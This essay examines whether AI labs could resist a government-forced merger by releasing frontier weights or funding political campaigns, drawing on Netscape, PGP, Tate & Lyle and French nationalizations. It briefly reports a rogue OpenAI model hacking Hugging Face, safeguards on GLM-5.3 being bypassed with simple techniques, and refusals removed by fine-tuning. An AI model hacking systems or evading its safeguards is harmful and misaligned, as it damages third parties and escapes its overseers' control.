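Netscape's browser was the most popular in the mid-1990s, until Microsoft began spending heavily on its own and giving it away. By January 1998 Netscape's market share had fallen to about 60 percent and the company was considering cutting up to 400 jobs, according to CNNfn's *Netscape frees up browser* (1998). On January 22 Netscape made its browser free and promised to publish the source code of the next version, which it did on March 31.

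Netscape's stated reasons were commercial. In its press release, which Baker (2008) reproduces in *Anyone remember this?*, the company said that thousands of outside programmers would improve the browser and that more users would mean more buyers for its business software and services. By then, Netscape also had less browser income to lose. Separate sales of browser software had fallen from about 45 percent of revenue at the end of 1996 to about 13 percent a year later. To replace all of that income, the rest of the business would have had to grow by 82 percent in 1996 (45/55) but only 15 percent a year later (13/87). This calculation ignores costs and the paid editions that Netscape kept, but it shows why the company gave the browser away when it did.

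Kathryn Hale, an analyst at the research firm Dataquest, also saw the release as an attack on Microsoft. Making the browser free would only have matched Microsoft's terms, but Microsoft could never publish its own code. Publishing the browser's code also gave other companies a free base from which to challenge Windows.

The release did not save Netscape. AOL agreed to buy the company that November, and Microsoft's browser came to dominate the market. But the project that began with Netscape's code later produced Firefox.

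### Meta's models

Meta was better placed than Netscape to offer a free alternative to a rival's product. It earns its money from advertising, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in an open letter in July 2024 that releasing the company's Llama models did not undercut its revenue, and that Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system.

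A free model can lower the price a lab can charge for a better one. Suppose a customer values a closed model's work at 10 and a free model's at 8, and running the free one costs 1. The free model leaves the customer 7 better off, so the closed lab can charge at most 3, rather than up to 10. Meta would lose almost nothing by publishing the free model.

This only works if the free model is good. Llama 4's poor reception in 2025 forced Meta to change its strategy, according to 观察者网's *扎克伯格：与中国相比，美国有个明显劣势* (2026). The company then built an expensive new team, which developed the Muse models.

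Meta returned to open releases in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a single personal computer. Zuckerberg published an essay with it, warning against leaving advanced AI under the control of a few companies, governments or other institutions. Chan's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that most other labs build AI for companies and governments, and that this would shift power away from individuals.

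In October Meta released the weights of a far larger model, Muse Spark Open, which it calls the most capable open-weight model from the United States. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the release is meant to spread the benefits of AI to everyone and help safety research across the field. The license has limited commercial terms, so Meta keeps some control over the model. Meta had launched a newer family of models three days earlier, according to Riley (2026) in *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*.

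### Lobbying for open models

In his August essay, Zuckerberg also asked the government for fewer restrictions on American open models. He said they were at a disadvantage against Chinese ones because American labs face more limits on their training data. He also defended distillation, which means training a smaller model on a stronger model's output. The administration had promised to stop Chinese companies from doing this to American models.

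On July 24, with Washington considering a ban on Chinese models, Nvidia and 24 other companies signed a letter urging officials not to restrict open-weight models broadly. James (2026) notes in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model. The signers included chipmakers, server vendors and cloud operators, whose products people need to run a free model. Netscape had a similar interest when it hoped a free browser would sell its other software.

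According to Constantin's *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway* (2026), OpenAI and Google signed within days, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier lab that declined. Signing did not commit either company to publishing anything, and their leading models remain closed. OpenAI had released two open models, the gpt-oss family, in August 2025 (Hugging Face, *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!*, 2025). A year later, *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* still used the larger one to demonstrate OpenAI's own chip. This is only a hint that OpenAI had nothing newer to use, since an older model makes comparisons easier.

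An accident also strengthened the case for open models. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that a rogue OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work.

### What each release was for

| Release | Weakening a rival | Shaping regulation | Making a takeover pointless |
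|---|---|---|---|
| PGP, 1991 | No evidence | Yes, by making a later ban harder to impose | The closest case, but the threat was a ban |
| Netscape, 1998 | Yes, on an analyst's reading | No evidence | No evidence |
| Meta's Llama and Muse models | Likely, since Meta had little revenue to lose | Yes, in 2026 | No evidence |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss, 2025 | Unclear | Unclear, though OpenAI later signed the letter | No evidence |

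Zuckerberg's warning about government control is the closest any of the companies comes to citing a possible takeover as a reason to release models. But in the coverage by Chan and Reuters, he does not link the releases to any threat to Meta, and Meta was publishing models years before officials talked about taking stakes in AI labs.

PGP is better evidence about bans than about takeovers. A government can't keep encryption out of people's hands once everyone has the program, but a government that wants to merge AI labs could still take over their staff and computing contracts after they release their weights. PGP's source code also taught other programmers how to write strong encryption, which Zimmermann says had worried the National Security Agency. Weights let other people run a model but don't show them how to train the next one.

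Zimmermann could also decide on his own to release PGP, because he had written it and given up on selling it. A lab's weights belong to a company with investors, and Netscape's example suggests that companies give a product away when it no longer earns much. An employee who shared Zimmermann's motive would have to take the weights from their employer before publishing them.

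## Would releasing frontier model weights defeat a consolidation?

Publishing a model would not necessarily stop a forced merger of AI labs, because the merger, unlike the ban that Zimmermann feared, would be aimed at more than one program. Suppose an American lab posts the weights of its best model a week before the government takes over the company. The release defeats the plan if the government wanted to keep that model's abilities out of other hands. If it wanted to control who trains the next models, the plan mostly survives, because the government can still take over the lab's staff and chip contracts.

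### What others would have and what they would lack

Anyone could download the model, run it, and fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). They would not need many chips of their own, because companies such as Fireworks host open models for paying customers. Fireworks alone processes more than 40 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). That is twice what OpenAI's own service for developers handled at the end of March.

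Washington could pressure hosts in the United States, where most of the hardware is. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. More than a quarter is therefore abroad, which is plenty for running a model but harder to assemble for training a better one.

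The weights would not show others how to train a successor. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the recipe for its training data. Labs also guard their methods separately from their weights. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR's testers found most informative, which Anthropic said was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

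Anyone who downloaded the weights would also lack a continuing supply of user data. jhallard describes how labs use people's preferences, odd requests and session records to train the next model. A published model reflects the data its lab had collected by then, but whoever downloads it has to find new users to collect more.

Staff are the hardest part to judge. A released model brings no researchers with it, but coding models now do some of the researchers' work. jhallard mentions reports that xAI's engineers programmed with Claude until Anthropic cut them off, which Anthropic couldn't have done if xAI had held the weights. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80 percent of the speedup due to AI. They forecast that in 2027 AI will probably become good enough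 that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. If they are right, publishing a model would also give others some of the research labor, and they would mainly lack chips.

### How far open models trailed in late 2026

Releasing frontier weights adds less if free models are already nearly as good. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by taking an open model's score on a common index and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On December 3, the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

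The French lab Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, The Next Web reported. Since Kimi led all open models, Large 4 was also at least 93 days behind.

Other measures give somewhat longer gaps, especially in cybersecurity, which Barry examined for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| What the measure covers | Source | Gap |
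|---|---|---|
| General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | 93 days |
| General ability, Ergo | Raschka | 177 days |
| Length of tasks completed | Mozilla | About 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | Barry | 6–7 months |

These scores may overstate the abilities of open models. Epoch also gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. None reliably met its standards, and the open models struggled even on well-defined tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

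Flagship open models have usually matched an earlier closed model within two to six months. If that pattern holds, publishing the weights of Fable 5.2 would give the world capabilities it would have by spring anyway. Publishing a stronger model that the lab had kept internal would add more. A release would also add more if the lab's rivals depend on distillation, because they could no longer distill the merged company's models if it stopped selling access to them.

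### Which plans a release would defeat

Anthropic has already voluntarily restricted access to a dangerous model, as a government might. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that the Chinese company Zhipu AI had published a model with similar abilities.

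Containment therefore gave defenders a head start of several months, which publishing Mythos Preview in April would have eliminated. But the state could not have kept such abilities scarce for much longer by taking over Anthropic, or even every American lab. A single release could easily defeat a plan to contain a capability, and foreign open models would soon weaken the plan even without such a release.

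Releasing the weights would do less to hinder a government that wants to control future training. The government would still inherit the staff who stayed, the unpublished research, the contracts for computing power and any model then in training, although competitors would have a better starting point.

Releasing the weights would, however, make the merged company poorer. Cloutier and colleagues write that some investors already fear that open models will ruin the leading labs' margins by staying close to the best closed models at a fraction of the cost. A free copy of the best model would shrink those margins faster. The government would still inherit the labs' computing bills, so a plan that counted on AI revenue to pay for itself might need taxpayers' money instead.

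### How fast a released model falls behind

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best public models can now do tasks of up to 27 hours. If the trend held, a model published today would be competing in a year with models that could do 270 hours of work, or nearly seven working weeks.

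The table shows how many times longer the frontier's horizon would be than the released model's. The middle column uses Mozilla's slower estimate for closed models, and the last column uses a hypothetical frontier whose horizon doubles only once a year.

| Time since release | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 5.5 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
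| 12 months | 10 | 4.5 | 2 |

The doubling time looks fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. At that pace, the gap after a year would be a factor of about 8 to 13. The horizons themselves are much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

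It is less clear what a tenfold gap means in practice. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's measurements of their own staff's work. At an 80 percent success rate, estimates in line with the trend were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implied. If Naam is right, an old model stays useful for longer than the table suggests.

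All of this assumes that somebody keeps improving the frontier. A government that merged the labs to slow them down would also slow the released model's decline. In the last column of the table, a year-old release is only a factor of 2 behind the frontier, and foreign labs would have had that year to build on it. A release would therefore undermine a plan to slow down more than a plan to race ahead.

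### What does not wear off

A model that can do 27 hours of skilled work today will still be able to do it in a year, and will probably be cheaper to run. Mozilla calculates that the price of using the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about sixtyfold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year. Some of that drop came from newer, more efficient models, so the cost of running one frozen model would fall more slowly. Prices can also rise, as DeepSeek's did in August.

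Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals and add skills that the original developers left out, but it takes some expertise. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 18 percent named difficulty with fine-tuning as a problem, and 27 percent named the cost of computing.

Tests of GLM-5.3 show how much harm a model behind the frontier could do. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave it security fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. For about $1,000 of computing per version, it worked out the underlying flaws and built attacks on six recent versions. An attacker could have read a victim's files and stolen saved passwords just by getting the victim to load a web page. The tests were controlled and nobody was attacked, but Firefox has about 200 million users.

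Better models in defenders' hands help only partly here, because the attack happens after the fix exists and before people install it.

Safeguards would not hold up well after a release either. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, GLM-5.3's developer, so it has an interest in that comparison. But part of Claude's protection is software that screens requests on Anthropic's servers, and anyone running published weights on their own machines could leave that software out.

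Most of the people exposed to these risks would have no part in the dispute between the lab and the government. The lab's owners or one of its employees would decide on the release, and browser users and hospitals would bear the consequences. A mistaken release could not be reversed. Commerce lifted its June controls on Anthropic's models within three weeks, but if a lab learned a month after publishing that its model could help somebody make a weapon, it could not get the copies back.

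### If every lab published everything

Publishing can also reduce danger, at least in theory. In Gan's model of three labs racing for a commercial prize, if each lab immediately publishes all its capability findings, the labs slow to the pace they would choose together.

In a private race, a lab that does more research benefits from all the time it saves and improves its odds of winning the prize. If every finding is public, all three labs work from one shared frontier, and the same extra research moves it only a third as far. The lab saves a third as much time and gains no advantage over its rivals, but adds as much danger as before. Each lab therefore accepts delay on the same terms as under Gan's common rule, and research falls from 50 percent of computing power to 0.06 percent. Removing the contest for the prize without sharing the findings would reduce research to 0.33 percent.

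Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this. A late release gives the publishing lab a head start for as long as it waits. Labs keep some research private, which restores a reason to hurry. And published findings reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

A single release before a takeover is even further from Gan's ideal. One lab would release its weights once, without the findings behind them. The other labs would learn something from the release without publishing anything themselves, so they would have as much reason to race as before.

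A merger, like publishing everything, puts the labs to work on one shared frontier, and in Gan's model a single lab goes as slowly as three labs that publish everything. Labs that wanted to avoid a merger could offer to share their findings with one another instead. Gan notes that sharing only among American labs would also require keeping foreign labs out.

### What stands in the way

Shareholders would rarely want a release. Suppose a lab is worth 100, a takeover is certain, and the government will pay 40. Publishing the weights halves the lab's value to 50, and a takeover would then pay 20. The owners gain only if publishing cuts the chance of a takeover to below a third, because 50 × 2/3 + 20 × 1/3 = 40. A government that mainly wants the staff and chips would have little reason to drop its plans because the weights were public. Publishing would make more sense for an owner who expected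 no compensation, since that owner would have nothing to lose.

The labs' positions on safety are another obstacle. According to Masnick (2026), Anthropic had not released a single open-weight model by late July, although it said that month that it opposed blanket bans on them (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, 2026). In June, it also promised the Commerce Department that it would give government testers early access to models with national-security uses. A sudden release would break with all of this and alienate the safety researchers whose departure the lab most fears.

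The law is a weaker barrier to release. A lab that had received no order could probably publish its weights lawfully, and American export rules do not cover already public technology that anyone may pass on. If the Commerce Department sent the lab a letter first, the government would argue that the weights were controlled until they were published, and the lab would argue that the rules do not cover publication. The encryption cases of the 1990s never settled that question.

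Congress may settle this question. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would impose a duty of care on AI companies. For now, the government's safety review of new models does not cover open-weight ones, as Cloud Watch (2026), a Japanese trade site, reported in August. A duty of care could also make a lab pay for some of the harm caused by releasing its weights. But if the lab released them just before a takeover, the state, as its new owner, might have to pay instead.

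An employee acting alone would face fewer of these obstacles, having no shareholders to answer to and perhaps caring more about who controls the technology than about its price. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. A leaker at a frontier lab would have to get past much tighter security, and stealing trade secrets can mean ten years in prison in the United States. Reputable American hosts would probably refuse to run stolen weights, though foreign ones might not.

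A lab's management also cannot promise to prevent a leak. Executives can agree with the government not to publish the weights, but they can't guarantee that every engineer with access will comply, and a threatened takeover would give some of those engineers their first reason to copy the files.

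## Tate & Lyle's campaign against nationalization and AI company politics

A lab's shareholders would lose money if it published its weights, so owners who want to stop a takeover have more reason to fight it politically than to publish. The British sugar refiner Tate & Lyle campaigned against nationalization in 1949, when the governing Labour Party proposed to nationalize it. Labour lost power two years later and the company stayed private, though its campaign was only one of several possible causes. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies, their executives and their investors spent far more on American politics than Tate & Lyle had spent on its campaign, but mostly to influence how the government regulates AI.

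### Mr Cube

In April 1949 Labour published *Labour Believes in Britain*, a policy document that proposed public ownership of every company that made or refined sugar and complained that "one concern" dominated the industry. Tate & Lyle did about 53 percent of Britain's sugar refining, and its directors were sure that Labour meant their company, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Morgan v Tate & Lyle Ltd* (1953), a tax case that arose from its campaign against nationalization.

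The company had started preparing before the document came out. On March 31 it hired Aims of Industry, a public relations group that promoted free enterprise, for five years at £5,000 a year, and agreed to put £75,000 into an account for the campaign. According to the House of Lords' judgment in *Morgan v Tate & Lyle Ltd* (1954), the directors also asked Labour's policy committee to meet a deputation, without success. In September the stockholders authorized the directors to do "everything in their power" to stop the takeover.

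Tate & Lyle's best advertising space was the two million sugar cartons it sold each day. In the summer of 1949 it printed slogans such as "Tate, Not State" on them, Time reported. Britain still rationed sugar, and in July a member of Parliament complained that the company was putting political propaganda on rationed food, according to Hansard (1949). The Ministry of Food said it had no power to intervene.

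Tate & Lyle added Mr Cube, a sugar lump with a face and thin limbs, to its slogans in late summer. The first carton showed him pointing at sugar pouring out of a hole in a box. Time's *Tate v. State* credits the character to Roy Hudson, a former journalist and psychological-warfare expert, while *Tate & Lyle's Mr. Cube* (2013), a post on an animation blog, names Bobby St John Cooper as the artist. The post also quotes the historian David Kynaston, who says the campaign used delivery trucks, press advertisements, free ration-book holders and millions of leaflets that shopkeepers handed out. He calls it "astonishingly effective" and thinks the government had no answer to it.

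The campaign was cheap relative to the capital at stake. By October 1949 it had cost £29,398, about half of it for material aimed specifically at nationalization. Including five years of fees, the company had committed £100,000, or about 1 percent of its issued capital of just over £8 million. Because Labour compensated the owners of industries it nationalized, stockholders might have feared losing only a tenth of that capital, or about £800,000. In that case, by the inequality in the first section, the campaign was worthwhile if it cut the chance of a takeover by more than 12.5 percentage points, since 0.125 × £800,000 = £100,000. If they feared losing half, a cut of 2.5 points would have been enough.

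Tate & Lyle also deducted the cost of the campaign from its taxable profits, which the House of Lords allowed in 1954. HMRC's *BIM35570*, a page of official tax guidance, describes considerable disagreement among the judges, but the majority held that the company had been defending its trade and assets. The company's lawyer accepted that money spent only to stop a change of shareholders would not have qualified, so the ruling would not have covered a campaign against the kind of government share stakes that Washington discussed in 2026.

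### Was it election spending?

British law limited what each candidate could spend. Section 63 of a 1949 act also made it a crime for anyone else to spend money "with a view to" getting a candidate elected, unless the candidate's agent had agreed. Tate & Lyle's campaign helped Labour's opponents, because no other party proposed to nationalize sugar. According to the New Statesman, the company's president, Lord Lyle, was a former Conservative member of Parliament who had once given up a seat so that Winston Churchill could return to the Commons.

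In December 1949 the attorney general, Sir Hartley Shawcross, told the Commons that the legality of such spending would depend on its likely effect on an election. Ten days after his first statement, he accepted in a written answer that the crime required intent. The Spectator's *Mr. Cube and the Law* (1950), a hostile article, suggested that the government might be bluffing to silence the companies and pointed out that it had prosecuted nobody.

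The unclear law hurt Labour too. The party canceled its own Jubilee celebrations partly because it feared that the cost would count against its candidates, according to Pack's *Why would people be covering up election posters*. A court settled the point only after Labour had left office, when the judge in *Regina v Tronoh Mines Ltd* (1952) held that section 63 did not cover an advertisement attacking a party in general. The Conservative home secretary declined to change the law, according to Hansard (1952).

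A critic quoted in The Spectator's *Propaganda and the Election* objected instead that Tate & Lyle printed slogans on every packet, so nobody could buy packet sugar without the propaganda. This overstated the company's hold on the market, but a shopper with a ration book could not easily go elsewhere. An AI company could similarly slant its chatbot's answers, and the slant would be much harder to spot than a slogan on a carton.

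### Why sugar stayed private

In the February 1950 general election, Labour's majority fell from 146 seats to 5. It lost the next election in October 1951, and the new government reversed Labour's nationalization plans, according to The National Archives. Noon's *Goodbye, Mr Cube* calls the cartoon a symbol of Labour's setback in 1950.

It is harder to show that Mr Cube caused the setback. Labour won more votes in 1950 than in 1945, and in 1951 it won its highest total yet, beating the Conservatives in votes but not in seats. Many voters were tired of rationing, shortages and controls, and the Conservatives had been campaigning on these since 1946. Labour's majority in 1950 was only five, so losing three more seats would have ended it. The sugar campaign could therefore have mattered even if its effect was small, but so could almost any other small influence on the vote.

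The case for the plan was also weak. According to Chalmin, who wrote a history of the company, the Ministry of Food already controlled sugar closely, and few people had been arguing about it. Consumers had little to gain. The Socialist Party of Great Britain's *Mr. Cube the Economist* reports that a 1951 Tate & Lyle advertisement put the company's dividends at a seventh of a farthing, or 1/28 of a penny, per pound of sugar. By that figure, someone who bought 50 pounds a year would have saved less than two pence if the dividends had vanished.

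Insurance provides better evidence that a campaign could change Labour's mind. Before the 1950 election, while insurers were campaigning hard, Labour replaced its plan for state ownership of part of their industry with a plan for ownership by policyholders. Labour made no such concession to sugar refiners. In 1958 Commercial Motor, a road haulage magazine, wrote that it was hard to say whether Mr Cube or Labour's own disillusionment had ended the plans. It added that the vigorous campaigns immediately after the war had achieved nothing.

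Steel companies opposed nationalization too, and they lost. Labour passed a law to nationalize them in November 1949, while it still had its large majority, and took over the companies in February 1951. The Conservatives passed a law in 1953 to sell them back, and most returned to private owners over the following decade. In 1958 members of Parliament argued about the steel companies' spending on propaganda against another takeover, according to Hansard, and in 1967 Labour nationalized most of the industry again.

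The Conservatives could sell the steel companies because Labour had bought their shares but kept the companies separate. A merged AI lab would be hard to split up once its research teams had mixed and its weaker models had been discontinued. A model also falls behind in months, while a steelworks keeps most of its value for two years. Lab owners would therefore have more reason than steel owners did to fight a takeover before it happened, instead of waiting for a friendlier government to reverse it.

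### Who paid for AI politics

American companies do not face the legal doubt that Tate & Lyle faced, because a 2010 Supreme Court ruling allows them to spend unlimited sums on elections. They usually do so through super PACs, which are committees that must act independently of candidates. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies and prominent industry figures gave more than $180 million to super PACs and groups that hide their donors ahead of the 2026 midterms. The center wants to overturn the rules that allow this.

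Two rival networks dominated the spending. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm has invested in OpenAI, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors.

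Two former members of Congress set up Public First Action in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) said both donations were for public education and policy work and could not go toward influencing any candidate's election. That restriction may matter less than it seems, since the group can use the $40 million for policy work and spend more of its other money on elections. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, before Anthropic's second gift, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Dario Amodei also gave the network $1 million of his own money, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*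 (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Anthropic |
| Aim | Light regulation, and one federal law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Alex Bores's primary in New York | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |
| November 2026 | Lost the competitive races it focused on | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |

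### What the money bought

The largest fight was over Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future opposed him, and he lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and broadly agreed with him on regulation.

After that, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge's analysis of election filings, published a few days before the vote, found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election seats. Leading the Future's largest expenditure was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

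Overall win rates are a poor measure of a super PAC's influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) shows this for the cryptocurrency super PACs, which were the model for the AI ones. The main crypto network backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive races. Backing likely winners may still buy goodwill in Congress.

Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, uses a different tracker that ran to November 6 and finds $72.3 million, of which $27.9 million came from the side that wanted lighter rules and $44.4 million from committees that wanted stronger ones. Some of those committees got their money from unions and Democratic donors rather than Anthropic.

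Party probably affected the results more than AI money did. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, which would explain why Public First did well with Democrats and badly with Republicans. But voters were also hostile to the industry itself, voting against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### What the spending was for

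Leading the Future's backers wanted to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who pushed them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). Axios reported in *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) that Public First Action opposed overriding state laws without a strong federal standard, and supported more transparency and export controls on chips. These fights are about regulation, and the filings and press coverage do not show either network campaigning against nationalization or a merger. The spending shows that the industry has the capacity to resist a takeover, but not that it has resisted one.

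AI labs could spend far more on politics than they have so far. Tate & Lyle committed about 1 percent of its issued capital to its campaign. One percent of OpenAI's valuation of more than $850 billion would be about $8.5 billion, over a hundred times what all the AI super PACs spent. The comparison is rough, because issued capital differs from market value. In 2026 the labs' money also went to opposing sides, and a plan that threatened all of them could lead them to fund the same side.

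Public opinion would be a bigger obstacle for AI companies than money. Tate & Lyle could use Mr Cube to openly ask shoppers to choose it over the state, but AI companies would be appealing to voters who have just rejected their data centers. The companies might prefer not to mention AI at all. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one advertisement praising a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA" and another promoting a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

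Labs can also try to write the law. On October 16, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would have let the government block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws, and the company promised to rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough". In July, Anthropic had said that governments should ultimately have a way to slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophic harm, without mentioning a court or an imminent danger.

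The draft bill comes closest of all these efforts to protecting a lab from a takeover. A government that wanted to push labs into merging could refuse to let them sell their newest models, and the bill would have made that harder. There is no evidence that Anthropic had this in mind, and the June export controls on its models are a simpler explanation.

### When political resistance serves the public

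Racing increases the danger for everyone, at least in Gan's model, and nobody can recall published weights. A political campaign has neither drawback, and it leaves the decision about nationalization open. Labour could respond to the Mr Cube campaign, and British voters later elected a government that nationalized steel a second time.

Whether resistance to mergers helps the public depends on whether it stops bad plans more often than good ones. Suppose half of all merger plans would benefit the public by 100 and half would harm it by 100. Resistance that stops 60 percent of the bad plans and 20 percent of the good ones has an average net benefit of 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 20 = 20 per plan. Resistance that stops 40 percent of each has an average net benefit of zero.

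Lawsuits and open argument are more likely to help people tell the two apart than advertisements about something else. In Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, officials had to defend their reasoning before judges, one of whom thought they had misread the law. If Forethought is right that merging the labs would probably do more harm than good, this kind of scrutiny would be valuable, even when a lab pays for it out of self-interest.

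But campaign spending tends to favor owners, whatever the merits of the plan. Each of Tate & Lyle's stockholders had far more at stake than a shopper who might save two pence a year. An AI merger that prevented a disaster could create the same imbalance with much higher stakes, because everyone would share the benefit while the loss fell on a few shareholders who could afford to fight.

Delay can also defeat a justified plan, even if its opponents never win the argument. Sugar refining changed little between 1949 and 1951, so Britain lost little by waiting for two elections. If a lab were about to train a system that it could not control, a lawsuit that postponed government action by six months could do as much damage as racing.

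## Notice and surprise: French nationalizations of 1981–1982 and the Suez Canal in 1956

A government that wanted to avoid a campaign like Tate & Lyle's, or months of lawsuits, could take over a company before its owners knew of the plan. Egypt seized the Suez Canal Company this way in 1956, after about two days of preparation. France's Socialists gave long notice. They promised to nationalize banks and industrial groups and won the presidency in May 1981, but did not have a valid law until February 1982. In the meantime, foreign investors bought control of an important part of one of the banks.

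### How part of Paribas got away

The French plan covered five industrial groups, 36 banks and two financial holding companies, according to the Assemblée nationale's *2e séance du 26 janvier* (1982). One of the holding companies, Paribas, had interests in 44 countries and earned most of its profit abroad. Its board had feared that the left would win an election in the late 1970s and nationalize the bank, so it set up ventures in Spain, Italy, West Germany and England to get capital out of French jurisdiction, according to *Compagnie Financiere de Paribas*, a company history. The conservatives stayed in power, and the bank was not nationalized at that time.

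In 1981 Paribas's chairman, Pierre Moussa, first tried to negotiate. He had friends among the new ministers and proposed moving the international business into a separate company, in which the state would hold only 20 percent. He argued that clients in the United States, Asia and the Arab countries would leave a state-owned bank (Brooks, 1981, *Paribas, France's Largest Bank, Rocked by Asset Stripping Scandal*). Warburg in Britain and a large Hong Kong finance company supported him, saying they would end their partnerships with Paribas unless the government found a more reasonable solution (Multinational Monitor, 1981). But the bill sent to parliament on September 17 included all of Paribas and promised only to sell its foreign holdings later.

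By then Paribas had already begun moving assets out of its French parent company. It moved almost $200 million of foreign assets to its Swiss subsidiary, Paribas-Suisse, and transferred ownership of Paribas-Suisse to other subsidiaries. In October a Swiss holding company called Pargesa offered about $420 million for control of Paribas-Suisse. Its backers included a Canadian investment group and A.G. Becker, a New York investment bank in which Paribas held a stake. The finance minister, Jacques Delors, made Moussa announce that Paribas opposed the bid, but Pargesa was still able to buy 60 percent because the French parent no longer held the shares. The Swiss business made up nearly 40 percent of Paribas's international holdings. Paribas also lost control of its Belgian subsidiary that month.

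Communist senators blamed the conservative opposition, which had proposed more than a thousand amendments to the bill. Their *Proposition de résolution tendant à la création d'une commission d'enquête* (Dumont, Beaudeau and colleagues, 1981) argues that the delay gave "big capital" time to build its scheme. The dates don't really support that claim. Pargesa made its offer about a month after the bill appeared, and Paribas had moved a stake in the Canadian group to Switzerland as early as May. Owners started acting when they learned who would govern, so a faster debate would have come too late to stop much of this.

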